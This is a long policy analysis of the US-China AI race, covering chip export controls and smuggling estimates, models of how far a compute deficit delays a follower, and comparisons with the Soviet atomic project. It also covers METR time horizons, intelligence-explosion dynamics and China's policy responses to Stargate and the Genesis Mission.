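The total is about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or 14 per cent of the roughly 20 million that the leading chip designers had sold worldwide. A second ChinaTalk analyst independently reached nearly the same number by estimating how much compute Chinese models would need. ChinaTalk still considers the estimate accurate only to within an order of magnitude.

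Other estimates of China's share are lower because they leave out some of these sources. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, which excludes smuggled and rented chips, gives Chinese companies just over 5 per cent of leading AI compute at the end of 2025, a share that had been falling. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that about 10 per cent of the compute sold since 2022 had ended up in China, compared with 72 per cent in the United States.

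Smuggling is the hardest source to measure. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Its central estimate is well above ChinaTalk's figure. The uncertainty comes mostly from not knowing how many smugglers get caught. Customs records offer an independent clue. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China.

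The November rule targets the largest source in the table, which accounts for more than a third of the total. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use distant data centres for large training runs, because signals take too long to travel. That seems wrong, because the chips in a training run have to communicate quickly with one another but can be far from the engineers who start the run.

The companies' expectations also suggest that rented chips matter. People familiar with the matter said in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) that Moonshot thinks losing all its overseas compute would lengthen the time between its major releases from six months to a year or more. Zhipu AI had already missed its November target for GLM-5.5, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, and the chip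 rule could push the release into 2027. These forecasts are anonymous, were made a week after the rule took effect, and come from people who may want Washington or Beijing to hear them. If each Moonshot release came out two months behind the best American models on sale, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did, and no other Chinese company released anything better, going from a release every six months to one a year would raise the average gap from five months to eight.

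Chinese factories cannot soon replace the chips that export controls block. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 and Nvidia 23 million. If Huawei could use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculated that even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, it would still produce less than half as much as Nvidia. Software is another obstacle. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips with the company's engineers on hand, but failed to complete a run and went back to Nvidia chips.

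These comparisons partly measure American spending. China's share of the world's compute would probably have fallen even without the controls, because American companies have bought more chips than most Chinese firms could afford. DeepSeek's trouble and Huawei's memory shortage are better evidence that the controls work, since both companies wanted something they could not easily buy.

### What a tenfold deficit costs a follower

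A simple model shows how much time such a shortage might cost. Suppose a model's ability depends only on effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, or how much capability a given amount of compute buys. A follower has a tenth of the leader's compute but adopts every algorithmic improvement on the day the leader does. It reaches the leader's present level when growth has multiplied its effective compute by ten. If effective compute grows by a factor of G each year, then

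lag in years = ln 10 / ln G

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts the results of many tests on a single scale and estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year. If compute doesn't grow, G is 6 and the lag is about 15 months. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Josh You) reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If both sides' compute grows that fast, G is 15 and the lag falls to about 10 months.

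Other estimates change the result. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an older figure of threefold annual growth in efficiency. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* finds that total computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

| Annual growth in efficiency | Annual growth in compute | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
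| 6-fold | None | 15 |
| 6-fold | 2.5-fold | 10 |
| 6-fold | 3.3-fold | 9 |
| 3-fold | None | 25 |
| 3-fold | 2.5-fold | 14 |

Open-weight models trail the best American ones by three to seven months on most estimates, and by eight to ten on tests with secret questions. These gaps are mostly shorter than the model predicts. One likely reason is that a follower can concentrate its compute on a few training runs while the leader uses much of its own to serve customers, so the deficit in any one run may be well below tenfold. Another is distillation, and a fourfold boost from it would cut the predicted lag to about four months. That figure matches the observed gap suspiciously well, and other combinations of assumptions would fit it equally well. American companies also keep some models back, so the real gap may be closer to ten months than most estimates suggest.

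The model assumes that all algorithmic gains are shared at once, which biases it in the follower's favor. If the leader could keep each improvement to itself for six months, the lag would grow from ten months to fourteen. Some improvements may also work only in training runs too large for the follower to carry out.

Even so, a compute deficit seems to delay the follower only a little. With G at 15, each doubling of the deficit adds about three months to the lag, and a hundredfold deficit gives a lag of 20 months. To keep a rival four years behind, the length of the American atomic monopoly, the leader would need about 50,000 times as much compute. A complete embargo causes a longer delay because the follower's deficit grows every year. If the follower's compute stopped growing while the leader's continued, the lag would lengthen by about four months a year, from 10 months at the start to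 22 after three years.

A follower can be fewer months behind and still be just as far behind in ability. If AI took over most AI research and G rose to 1,000, a tenfold deficit would put the follower only four months behind, but the leader would gain as much in those four months as it now gains in ten months. Research also needs compute for experiments, so a follower short of chips would probably make fewer discoveries of its own, and it could not count on the leader to publish what the leader's AI had found.

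### Ore keeps, chips age

The uranium oxide that Soviet teams found in 1945 was just as useful when the production reactor started in 1948. Chips lose their value much faster. If sales of computing power grow steadily at 2.5 times a year, the past year's sales make up 60 per cent of all the computing power ever sold. A country that matched its rival today and then stopped buying would have 40 per cent as much computing power as its rival after one year and 16 per cent after two. Old chips fall behind even faster for running AI agents. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* finds that world capacity for this work grew 4.6-fold in a year in which raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, mainly because newer chips suit it better.

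One successful search for uranium in Germany therefore helped Stalin more than a shipload of smuggled chips can help Chinese companies, which have to find a new shipload of better chips every year. This is the strongest reason to think that chip controls can outperform the Trust.

An army could capture uranium in barrels or in the ground. A chip factory is much less useful to a conqueror, because it depends on machines, spare parts and technicians from several other countries. China could not keep the most advanced factories in Taiwan running for long without ASML.

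Third countries mattered in both periods. Groves needed Belgium to sell him the Congo's ore, and the United States needs the Dutch, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese governments to go along with its chip controls. Belgium profited from cooperating, whereas the United States is asking its allies' companies to give up sales to one of their largest markets, which gives those companies more reason to look for exceptions.

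Hatz notes that several proposals treat chips as the equivalent of fissile material and would deny them to countries outside a club that accepts common rules. The main weakness of such an embargo is that a trained model, unlike plutonium, can be copied. Anyone who obtains the model's parameters gets the benefit of all the chips that trained it. The copy still needs chips to run on, and a government that wanted millions of copies doing AI research at once would need an enormous number. An embargo can therefore still limit how much a rival does with a stolen model.

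### A secret project in Shenzhen

In December 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese engineers had finished a prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine early that year in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. The machine fills nearly a whole factory floor and produces EUV light, but at the time of the report it had not made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, though people close to the project, who described it as China's Manhattan Project, thought 2030 was more realistic.

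The project does resemble the Soviet one in some ways. The team includes former ASML engineers who work under false names. One was surprised to receive a false identity card with his signing bonus, and once inside he recognised former colleagues who were also using aliases. Huawei coordinates companies and state institutes across the country with thousands of engineers, and some of its staff sleep at work during the week. Around 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble lithography components while a camera films each desk. The project is part of a chip strategy led, according to state media, by Ding Xuexiang, a confidant of President Xi Jinping, much as Beria led the bomb project.

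The Chinese effort involves thousands of engineers, far fewer than the hundreds of thousands of people in Stalin's programme. The Shenzhen team is also trying to copy a commercial product, and it can buy parts of older ASML machines second-hand. Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer and now an analyst, told Reuters that success was only a question of time. The team has struggled most with the optics, because it cannot get mirrors like Zeiss's. In 2026, Epoch AI still thought Chinese-made machines were unlikely to make a difference before 2030.

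The dates suggest that denial helped provoke this project. Reuters calls the prototype the result of a six-year government initiative, which puts its start around 2019. The United States had begun pressing the Dutch in 2018, and in 2019 it barred American companies from supplying Huawei without a licence. China also launched its drive to recruit chip experts from abroad in 2019, with signing bonuses that started at 3 million yuan, about $420,000. One of Reuters' sources said the aim was to get the United States "100% kicked out" of China's supply chains, which people usually want after someone has used a supply chain against them.

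Beijing wanted its own chip industry before the export controls, and set up a national investment fund for it in 2014. Without the controls, it would probably have kept subsidising chipmakers while Chinese companies bought ASML's machines and Nvidia's chips. The controls seem to have added secrecy and urgency, and to have made Beijing willing to spend almost any amount to copy the ASML machine that is hardest to build. Nobody outside the Chinese government has the budgets from before and after 2018 that would show how large the change was.

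In Richardson's equation, denial raises *a*, the burden of effort on the rival, but it can also raise *k* and *g*, which represent the rival's motives. Controls can therefore provoke a rival and still leave it weaker, which is roughly what has happened with chips so far. The later risk is that the Shenzhen project succeeds, in which case *a* would fall again and Washington would permanently lose the chokepoint.

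China already has something close to a crash programme in lithography, which it began years before anyone in Washington proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI. Critics predict that such a project would drive China to a crash programme, but in this field it would increase China's effort by less than the Soviet precedent suggests. It could still prompt China to do more, because a DX rating would put American orders for chips ahead of everyone else's and Congress would probably tighten export controls to protect its investment.

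Washington may also find China's existing response hard to reverse. After Washington lifted its restrictions on the H20 in July 2025, Beijing restricted imports of the chip. Forkast reports that the American government approved H200 sales to ten large Chinese companies in May 2026, but that the deals stalled awaiting clearance from Chinese regulators. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* describes Beijing's dilemma of wanting both the best chips for its AI companies and customers for its chipmakers. Beijing would have less reason to hesitate if it expected the American supply to last.

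## A bomb that works or fails, and AI that improves by degrees

At the start of 1949 the Soviet Union had an industrial reactor, a new plutonium separation plant and an enormous workforce, but no bomb. By the end of August it had tested one. By contrast, a Chinese AI company that is short of chips already has a working model that people use, even if an American model works better. The sharp technical threshold was the last of the five factors behind the Soviet crash programme, and a race without such a threshold may run quite differently.

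### Critical mass

When a neutron splits a uranium or plutonium nucleus, the fission releases two or three more neutrons. Some of these escape through the surface of the metal, and others hit nuclei without splitting them. Let m be the number of new fissions that each fission causes on average. After n generations, a single fission has led to

mⁿ

fissions in the latest generation. If m is 1.01, a thousand generations multiply the fissions about 21,000-fold. If m is 0.99, they shrink to about one in 23,000 of the starting number and the reaction dies out. The critical mass is the amount of material at which m equals 1. It depends on density and shape as well as weight, which is why squeezing a ball of plutonium can make it explode. In a real bomb m is well above 1.01, and a generation lasts about a hundred-millionth of a second.

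Katja Grace's *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (2015) distinguishes this threshold from the leap in explosive power that nuclear weapons brought, which people often confuse with it. In 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT by weight. By 1945 the best one was 4,500 times as effective, and by 1960 about 5 million times. Ordinary explosives use chain reactions too, so the leap came from the energy source. A kilogram of TNT stores 4.6 megajoules, and a kilogram of uranium can release about 80 million. No fuel has an energy content near the middle of that gap.

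Grace doubts that critical mass explains much of the leap, because nobody knew that concentrating uranium mattered until after the discovery of fission in 1938. Even if physicists had built steadily stronger bombs over the next seven years, they would have made about a thousand years of ordinary progress each year.

Critical mass made a weak first bomb unlikely. *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (Grace, 2015) contrasts bombs with jet-powered cars, which were only slightly faster than other cars when they first overtook them. A reader objected that small nuclear explosions are possible, citing the Davy Crockett, a later American weapon with a yield of only 10 tons of TNT. But that weapon still had the yield of hundreds of times its own weight in TNT, and its designers had already mastered larger bombs.

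Grace sees no obvious parallel in AI to the gap between chemical and nuclear energy. The comparison with critical mass is more serious, because it concerns what might happen once AI can improve itself.

### What the early bombs cost

AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* finds that explosives had improved so slowly since gunpowder that the Nagasaki bomb's gain in power per kilogram equaled about 7,000 years of earlier progress. That figure assumes an exponential trend, but a linear one still gives more than 3,000 years. AI Impacts found no clear gain in power per dollar, however.

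| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Early atomic bombs, cost of one more | $16,800 |
| Early atomic bombs, average including development | $111,000 |

These figures are rough. The $16,800 comes from an anecdote about the Nagasaki raid, in which the pilot told an admiral just before take-off that his bomb had cost "about $25 million." The prices of TNT and ammonium nitrate leave out casings and other bomb parts, so they understate the cost of conventional bombing.

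The average cost per ton of explosive power fell as the factories made more bombs. AI Impacts divides about $20 billion among nine bombs of 20 kilotons each, which comes to about $111,000 per ton. If each further bomb cost $335 million, the price given in the anecdote in 2014 dollars, the average would have fallen to about $25,000 per ton by the hundredth bomb. The saving in aircraft was immediate. A B-29 bomber could carry at most about ten tons of ordinary bombs, so one atomic bomb matched the explosive energy of about 2,000 flights.

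But the Americans had very few atomic bombs for those aircraft. By one count that AI Impacts cites, they had built nine by the end of their 1946 tests and exploded five, leaving four. That is fewer than the nine Fuchs reported to Moscow for that year.

### Did four years' lead decide anything?

In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano suggests that a four-year lead in nuclear weapons gave a country a decisive advantage, and that no other technology gives such a large advantage for so short a lead. He guesses that two years would not have been enough. By his account, the weapons took about four years to develop and another four to substantially overtake conventional explosives.

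Christiano compares weapons by their cost per death. Atomic bombing was competitive with firebombing during the war, at very roughly $10,000 per death, if the cost of the Manhattan Project is divided among the bombs made by then. By 1950, with more than 100 bombs in stock, atomic bombing was about ten times cheaper. He thinks the United States could probably have stopped the Soviet Union from building a bomb but chose not to try. The mathematician John von Neumann argued at the time for attacking the Soviet Union before it had one.

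Several people who replied to Christiano disagreed. One pointed out that the United States never managed to impose its will on Moscow during its nuclear monopoly. Its B-29 and B-36 bombers were slow compared with the new jet fighters and might not have reached their targets. The replies' estimates of the 1948 stockpile range from about a dozen bombs, most of them unusable for lack of maintenance, to under a hundred. Another person added that the Soviet army could have answered an attack on Moscow by invading Western Europe. Some American planners also thought the Soviet Union would need ten or twenty years to build a bomb, so Washington did not know that its advantage would last only four years.

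One reader defended Christiano by arguing that the stockpile was small because the United States had decided not to exploit its monopoly. If the country had kept its factories on a war footing and maintained its bombs, it would have had many more, and it needed only enough to force a surrender. This is a fair point about what was physically possible, but it assumes a government that had decided on another war almost as soon as the last one ended. The replies are more convincing about the United States as it was. The stockpile passed 100 bombs at about the time of the first Soviet test, so the country hardly ever had both a large arsenal and a monopoly.

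The writer of the reply most relevant to AI argues that the bomb was not special, because a four-year lead in fighter aircraft, tanks or codebreaking would also have decided the Second World War. Tanks have no equivalent of critical mass, so a long lead can be decisive even in a technology that improves gradually. Another reader notes that the United States invented the bomb in 1945 but could not mass-produce it until after 1950, whereas people can copy finished software immediately. Chips would limit how many copies of a model a state could run, but the delay between invention and military effect could still be much shorter for AI than it was for the bomb.

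### From two seconds to a working week

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks, mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. The model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is roughly

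P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here h is the model's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, and b determines how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer.

On this curve, a model becomes steadily less reliable as tasks get longer, and there is no length at which it suddenly stops working. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists a 50 per cent horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, but an 80 per cent horizon of only about 70 minutes, which makes b about 0.6. On the same curve, the model would succeed 99 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 20 seconds, although METR considers that level too difficult to measure accurately.

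Horizons have also lengthened by degrees. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, according to a review of METR's original paper. That paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), gives about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The increase from two seconds to 40 hours amounts to about sixteen doublings in under eight years.

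The trend in time horizons is more certain than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

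*Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes another measure of progress, a single score that combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests. A model scores higher by doing well on hard benchmarks, meaning those that capable models do badly on. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. According to Globaia, which charts the index, the best score has risen from 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 174, and the record has passed from one laboratory to another 12 times.

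The index has started to rise faster, but it has not jumped. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April 2024, when the best score began to rise almost twice as fast as before. Since OpenAI released its first reasoning models that September, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year. Epoch AI gives a rate of 6 points a year for models without reasoning training.

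But an average of more than fifty benchmarks can hide a sudden gain in one ability. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tests how well the model solves problems without writing out its reasoning. The same researchers had predicted, using data up to April 2026, that models might exceed a horizon of 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra's horizon is probably already between 15 and 40 minutes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests how models handle unfamiliar problems, as calling the model a "meaningful step change". OpenAI chose that quotation to promote its product, but the missed forecast supports Kamradt's description.

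### Ten steps in a row

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, which were absent in smaller language models and appeared with little warning in larger ones. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that most of these jumps resulted from the choice of metric.

To see how this can happen, suppose a task has ten steps, a model has the same chance of getting each one right, and the examiner gives credit only if all ten are right.

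| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all ten |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A model that improves steadily at each step of a multi-step task can seem to improve suddenly if an examiner marks only whole tasks. It would look nearly useless when it gets 70 per cent of steps right and quite good at 95 per cent.

Yet the second examiner may be measuring what matters. Someone attacking a computer network in ten steps gains little from completing nine, so a defence ministry should care about the right-hand column. Schaeffer's reply does not make the jump harmless. The jump is still less sharp than the one at critical mass, because an attacker can often try again, whereas the Soviet programme had enough plutonium for only one bomb. A model with a 3 per cent chance of completing the attack has about even odds of succeeding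 at least once in 25 independent attempts.

METR's measure has a similar problem. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the apparent surges on the chart may come from measuring difficulty in human time.

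### The value of second place

If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, a company three months behind the leader will have a model that can complete tasks a little over half as long as the leader's model can, and a company seven months behind will have one that can complete tasks about a quarter as long. When the leader's model can do tasks that take a person a week, the followers' models can do tasks that take about one to three days. Businesses and armies could use such models for many things, whereas the plutonium the Soviet Union had in 1948 gave it no weapon.

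Gradual progress could weaken the incentive to race by making second place worth something. In Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, with winning alone worth 9 and second place worth 0, a government needs to be more than 50 per cent confident that its rival will hold back before it does the same. If second place is worth 0.5 instead, holding back has an expected value of 10p + 0.5(1 − p) and racing has one of 9p + (1 − p), where p is the probability that the rival holds back. The government then holds back if p is more than a third. Gradual progress may also make winning less valuable, since the winner has a smaller advantage over a rival a few months behind.

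But gradual progress also means the race has no clear end. No event like the Soviet test would show that a country had caught up in AI, and when the lead changes every few months, the leader can more easily believe it will stay ahead and the follower that it can catch up. A national AGI project would have no equivalent of the first atomic test, so Congress might have no obvious date to stop funding it.

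Crossing a threshold ends only one stage of a race. After the atomic bomb, both sides went on to build fusion bombs, which are ten to a thousand times more powerful according to one reply to Christiano. Without thresholds, a rival has less reason to start a crash programme, but also less reason to stop spending. For China, this makes a steady rise in effort more likely than a crash programme like the Soviet one of August 1945, as long as people are still the ones improving AI.

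### An intelligence explosion as critical mass

A threshold could still appear if AI takes over its own improvement. Grace explains that people who compare AI to a nuclear pile usually mean that more intelligence makes little difference until the AI's improvements to itself start causing further improvements, and then progress becomes too fast for the people who started it to keep up. AI's smooth progress so far does not refute this, because a pile in which each fission causes an average of 0.99 further fissions gives no spectacular sign of what it will do at 1.01.

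Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from a common way to model this:

dA/dt = cA^r

A is the AI's ability, however one measures it, and c is a constant. If r equals 1, ability grows exponentially. If r is less than 1, it grows more slowly. If r is greater than 1, each gain speeds up later ones so much that ability reaches infinity on a definite date, which Ord calls singular growth. Nobody expects ability to become infinite, but the equation might describe progress well until it ran into some limit.

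Several economists' models let AI researchers work on making AI more efficient, which increases the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. If the supply of chips stays fixed, these models give

r = 1 + λ − β

where λ measures how much more research gets done when more researchers work at once, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Growth is singular if λ exceeds β. With λ at 0.6, for instance, a β of 0.5 produces an explosion and a β of 0.7 does not. Two countries with similar laboratories could therefore have very different futures if one of them made research slightly easier to run in parallel. This is a serious objection to treating AI as a gradual technology, because being second could be worth a lot one year and almost nothing the next.

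Ord's own contribution weakens the comparison. The equation treats improvement as continuous, but AI improves in steps. Ord calls the time each step takes the generation time, a term he borrows partly from nuclear chain reactions. If there is a minimum generation time, only a limited number of steps can happen before any given date, so ability stays finite however much each step adds. Singular growth is possible only if generation times shrink towards zero quickly enough.

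In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AIs doing research that doubled computing speed in two years. Because they ran on the faster computers, they would make the next doubling in one year and the next in six months, and would reach infinite speed after four years. Suppose instead that no doubling can take less than three months. The first four doublings still take three years and nine months, but after that speed grows exponentially, 16-fold a year, and never becomes infinite.

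Ord thinks a minimum of this sort is very likely. Designing a successor to EUV lithography could take decades, and improving the main stage of a model's training takes months. An AI can revise the software around itself in seconds, but he expects the gains to run out quickly if the model stays the same. If each fission in a bomb caused 1.01 new ones, the reaction would grow 21,000-fold in about a hundred-thousandth of a second. An AI that doubled its ability every three months would need about three and a half years to improve by the same factor. A rival that understood what was happening would have time to respond.

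A slower intelligence explosion could still decide a race. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times faster, each year would bring a decade of progress, even without singular growth. A follower six months behind would then be behind by five years of progress at the old pace, which is longer than the American atomic monopoly lasted. He warns that such a gap would make it more likely that the winner takes everything.

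Sceptics doubt that AI research will accelerate so much. Rendall and colleagues cite the philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025) as one of the strongest arguments against an intelligence explosion. Thorstad argues that the idea depends on assumptions about growth that its supporters have not adequately defended. One is that research will stay productive as the easier discoveries run out, which in the economists' models means a low β. Ord also says in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, that self-improvement probably won't start an intelligence explosion, though he finds the idea credible.

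Evidence from AI laboratories shows progress accelerating, but so far by much less than a factor of ten. In November 2026 METR published a heavily redacted study that found AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If the pace has doubled, a three-month lead is now worth what a six-month lead was before.

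METR's latest tests suggest one reason why the figure is not higher. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff judged none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies have improved their models fastest at coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. It is much harder to check whether a new research direction was a good choice. The pace of research will continue to depend on human researchers if AI remains weak at such choices. But if companies find a way to train this judgement, a long period of modest acceleration could end quite quickly.

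Measurements may not settle in time whether growth will be singular. Ord shows that nobody can tell from returns over a limited period, because weak returns at one level of ability can give way to strong ones at another. He suggests that governments require leading laboratories to report their generation times, which would at least reveal whether those times were getting shorter.

A rival government would have to act on its beliefs about an intelligence explosion long before anyone could confirm them. Rendall and colleagues report the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence. They add that an unjustified fear of losing that deterrent could still make a state quick to attack in a crisis. If American officials justified a national AGI project by predicting an intelligence explosion, they would give Beijing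 a reason to fear coming second, even if AI kept improving gradually.

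## How China has responded to American AI programmes

Since January 2025 the White House has endorsed two AI programmes that sound like a national AGI project, Stargate and the Genesis Mission. China's behaviour after each is the closest we have to a direct test of how it would react to such a project. The test is weak because neither programme made the government responsible for building AGI, but unlike the Soviet precedent, it provides evidence about China.

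### Stargate, January 2025

Trump announced Stargate on 21 January 2025, his second day in office, with the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, a Japanese investment company. According to Business Insider (2025), the companies planned to spend $500 billion over four years on projects including 20 new data centres. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said this meant "we can create AI and AGI in the United States of America".

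Stargate received no government subsidies and was well under way before its Oval Office announcement, as Sullivan (2025) points out in *The Oval Office ‘Stargate Project’ reveal was just more tech industry genuflecting*, but anyone listening in Beijing could have taken the announcement for the start of a national AGI project. The government's role was to help with electricity and land. Callanan explains in *Will Musk shoot down “Stargate”?* that the companies needed permission to build on federal property.

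Beijing barely reacted in public to the Stargate announcement. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on January 22, 2025* (2025) records sixteen questions from the following day, on matters such as tariffs, TikTok and the Panama Canal, but none about Stargate. The ministry decides what goes into its transcripts, so this shows only that it did not want to make an issue of the announcement.

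Chinese state newspapers covered Stargate, the $500 billion American plan for AI infrastructure. Heng and Shao's *Musk causes stir over AI project in US* (2025), in China Daily, led with Elon Musk's claim that the backers did not have the money. The Global Times, a tabloid owned by the Communist Party's official newspaper, took the plan more seriously. In its *US’ $500 billion AI infrastructure investment to intensify global competition* (2025), a former research head at the Chinese company SenseTime predicted that Washington would use the next three to five years to widen its lead. The article added that China was considering a "top-down effort" of its own, and mentioned a national AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan (about $8.2 billion). But the state had already set up that fund, which amounted to less than 2 per cent of Stargate's headline figure.

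Within days of the Stargate announcement, Bank of China, a state-owned commercial bank, promised to provide the AI industry with one trillion yuan ($138 billion) in loans and investment over five years. TechPowerUp's *The Empire Strikes Back* (2025) described the plan as a rival to Stargate. A bank does not plan that much finance in less than a week, though its managers may have timed the announcement as a response. China was also building data centres before Stargate was announced. López, in *China is Keeping a Close Eye on the Stargate Project*, reports that it had finished or nearly finished at least 250 advanced ones by June 2024.

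### The Genesis Mission, November 2025

Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register, calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025) says the Department of Energy will connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and data in a "closed-loop" platform, in which AI helps plan each experiment and learns from the result. *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025) reports that the department hopes to double the productivity of American research.

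Genesis is run by the US Department of Energy, which inherited the Manhattan Project's laboratories. But its purpose is to use AI for science, and it leaves companies to develop frontier models. It was also created by executive order, which cannot appropriate money, so it began without anything like the priority for resources that Stalin gave the Soviet bomb project.

Genesis allows a better comparison than Stargate because China released major policy documents shortly before and after the order. The State Council issued AI Plus, China's main AI policy, in August 2025, three months before the order. The government presented its five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 in March 2026, a little over three months after the order. If Genesis had alarmed Beijing, the five-year plan should differ from AI Plus.

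*AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, a newsletter's review of the text, finds that China's plan largely reinforces the country's earlier AI Plus policy and repeats many of its formulations almost word for word. The drafters had time to add a counterpart to the American Genesis programme, since *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*, by Trivium China, notes that they included AI agents, which had become popular only in the previous few months. Their superiors may have ordered a response that does not appear in the published plan.

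### What the five-year plan is for

AI Plus is a policy for getting people and businesses to use AI. The government first announced it in 2024, before Stargate. The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026) reports that the new five-year plan makes AI Plus a top national priority and aims to integrate AI into 90 per cent of the economy by 2030. In the August 2025 policy, the 90 per cent figure refers more narrowly to the use of smart devices and AI agents.

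VandeHei's *Inside China's mind on AI* (2026) counts 52 mentions of AI in China's five-year plan, about five times as many as in the previous plan, and notes that a whole chapter covers computing power. Yet Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) calls the central government's tone "remarkably subdued" for a country whose developers had made seven of the 28 highest-scoring language models that March. Arcesati's *China's next five-year bet on AI*, written for the German research institute MERICS, says the plan's main aims are self-reliance and the spread of AI through the economy, and that it bets heavily on products such as humanoid robots.

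China has reasons for this policy that have nothing to do with the United States. VandeHei lists a population that has shrunk for four years in a row, youth unemployment of 19 per cent and a long housing slump. A government facing a shortage of workers would want robots even if no American company were trying to build AGI. (The unemployment figure points the other way, which may be one reason for the emphasis on "orderly" development.)

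The plan is about 140 pages long and covers AGI in less than half a sentence. After encouraging work on AI agents, robots and other technologies, it adds that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Trivium China calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document, and thinks the cautious verb "explore" means Beijing is not convinced that today's methods are the only route to AGI.

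The translation of the clause in China's five-year plan is also disputed. In an online discussion, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, the person who posted the clause found it worrying. Someone replied that the same Chinese phrase had appeared in AI plans since 2017, and cited an article arguing that it is closer to "general-purpose AI". If so, the clause is about versatile models and the plan contains no AGI goal. Under either translation, the clause falls well short of an order to build AGI.

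Trivium China notes that the plan's section on technological self-reliance calls on the state to take "extraordinary measures", which is the language of a crash programme. This fits Beijing's secret and very expensive lithography project. Beijing treats dependence on foreign technology as an emergency, but so far it does not seem to treat AGI as one.

### Who pays for AGI research in China

In China, the work openly aimed at AGI takes place in companies. In July 2026 Zhipu AI's founder, Tang Jie, told employees in an internal letter that the company would start an AGI research plan called "Touch High" (TechNode, *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research*, 2026). In *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), jacquesthibs writes that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".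 His impression is that Chinese AI companies have started to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. If so, they are preparing for a valuable product rather than the decisive weapon in Katzke and Futerman's argument.

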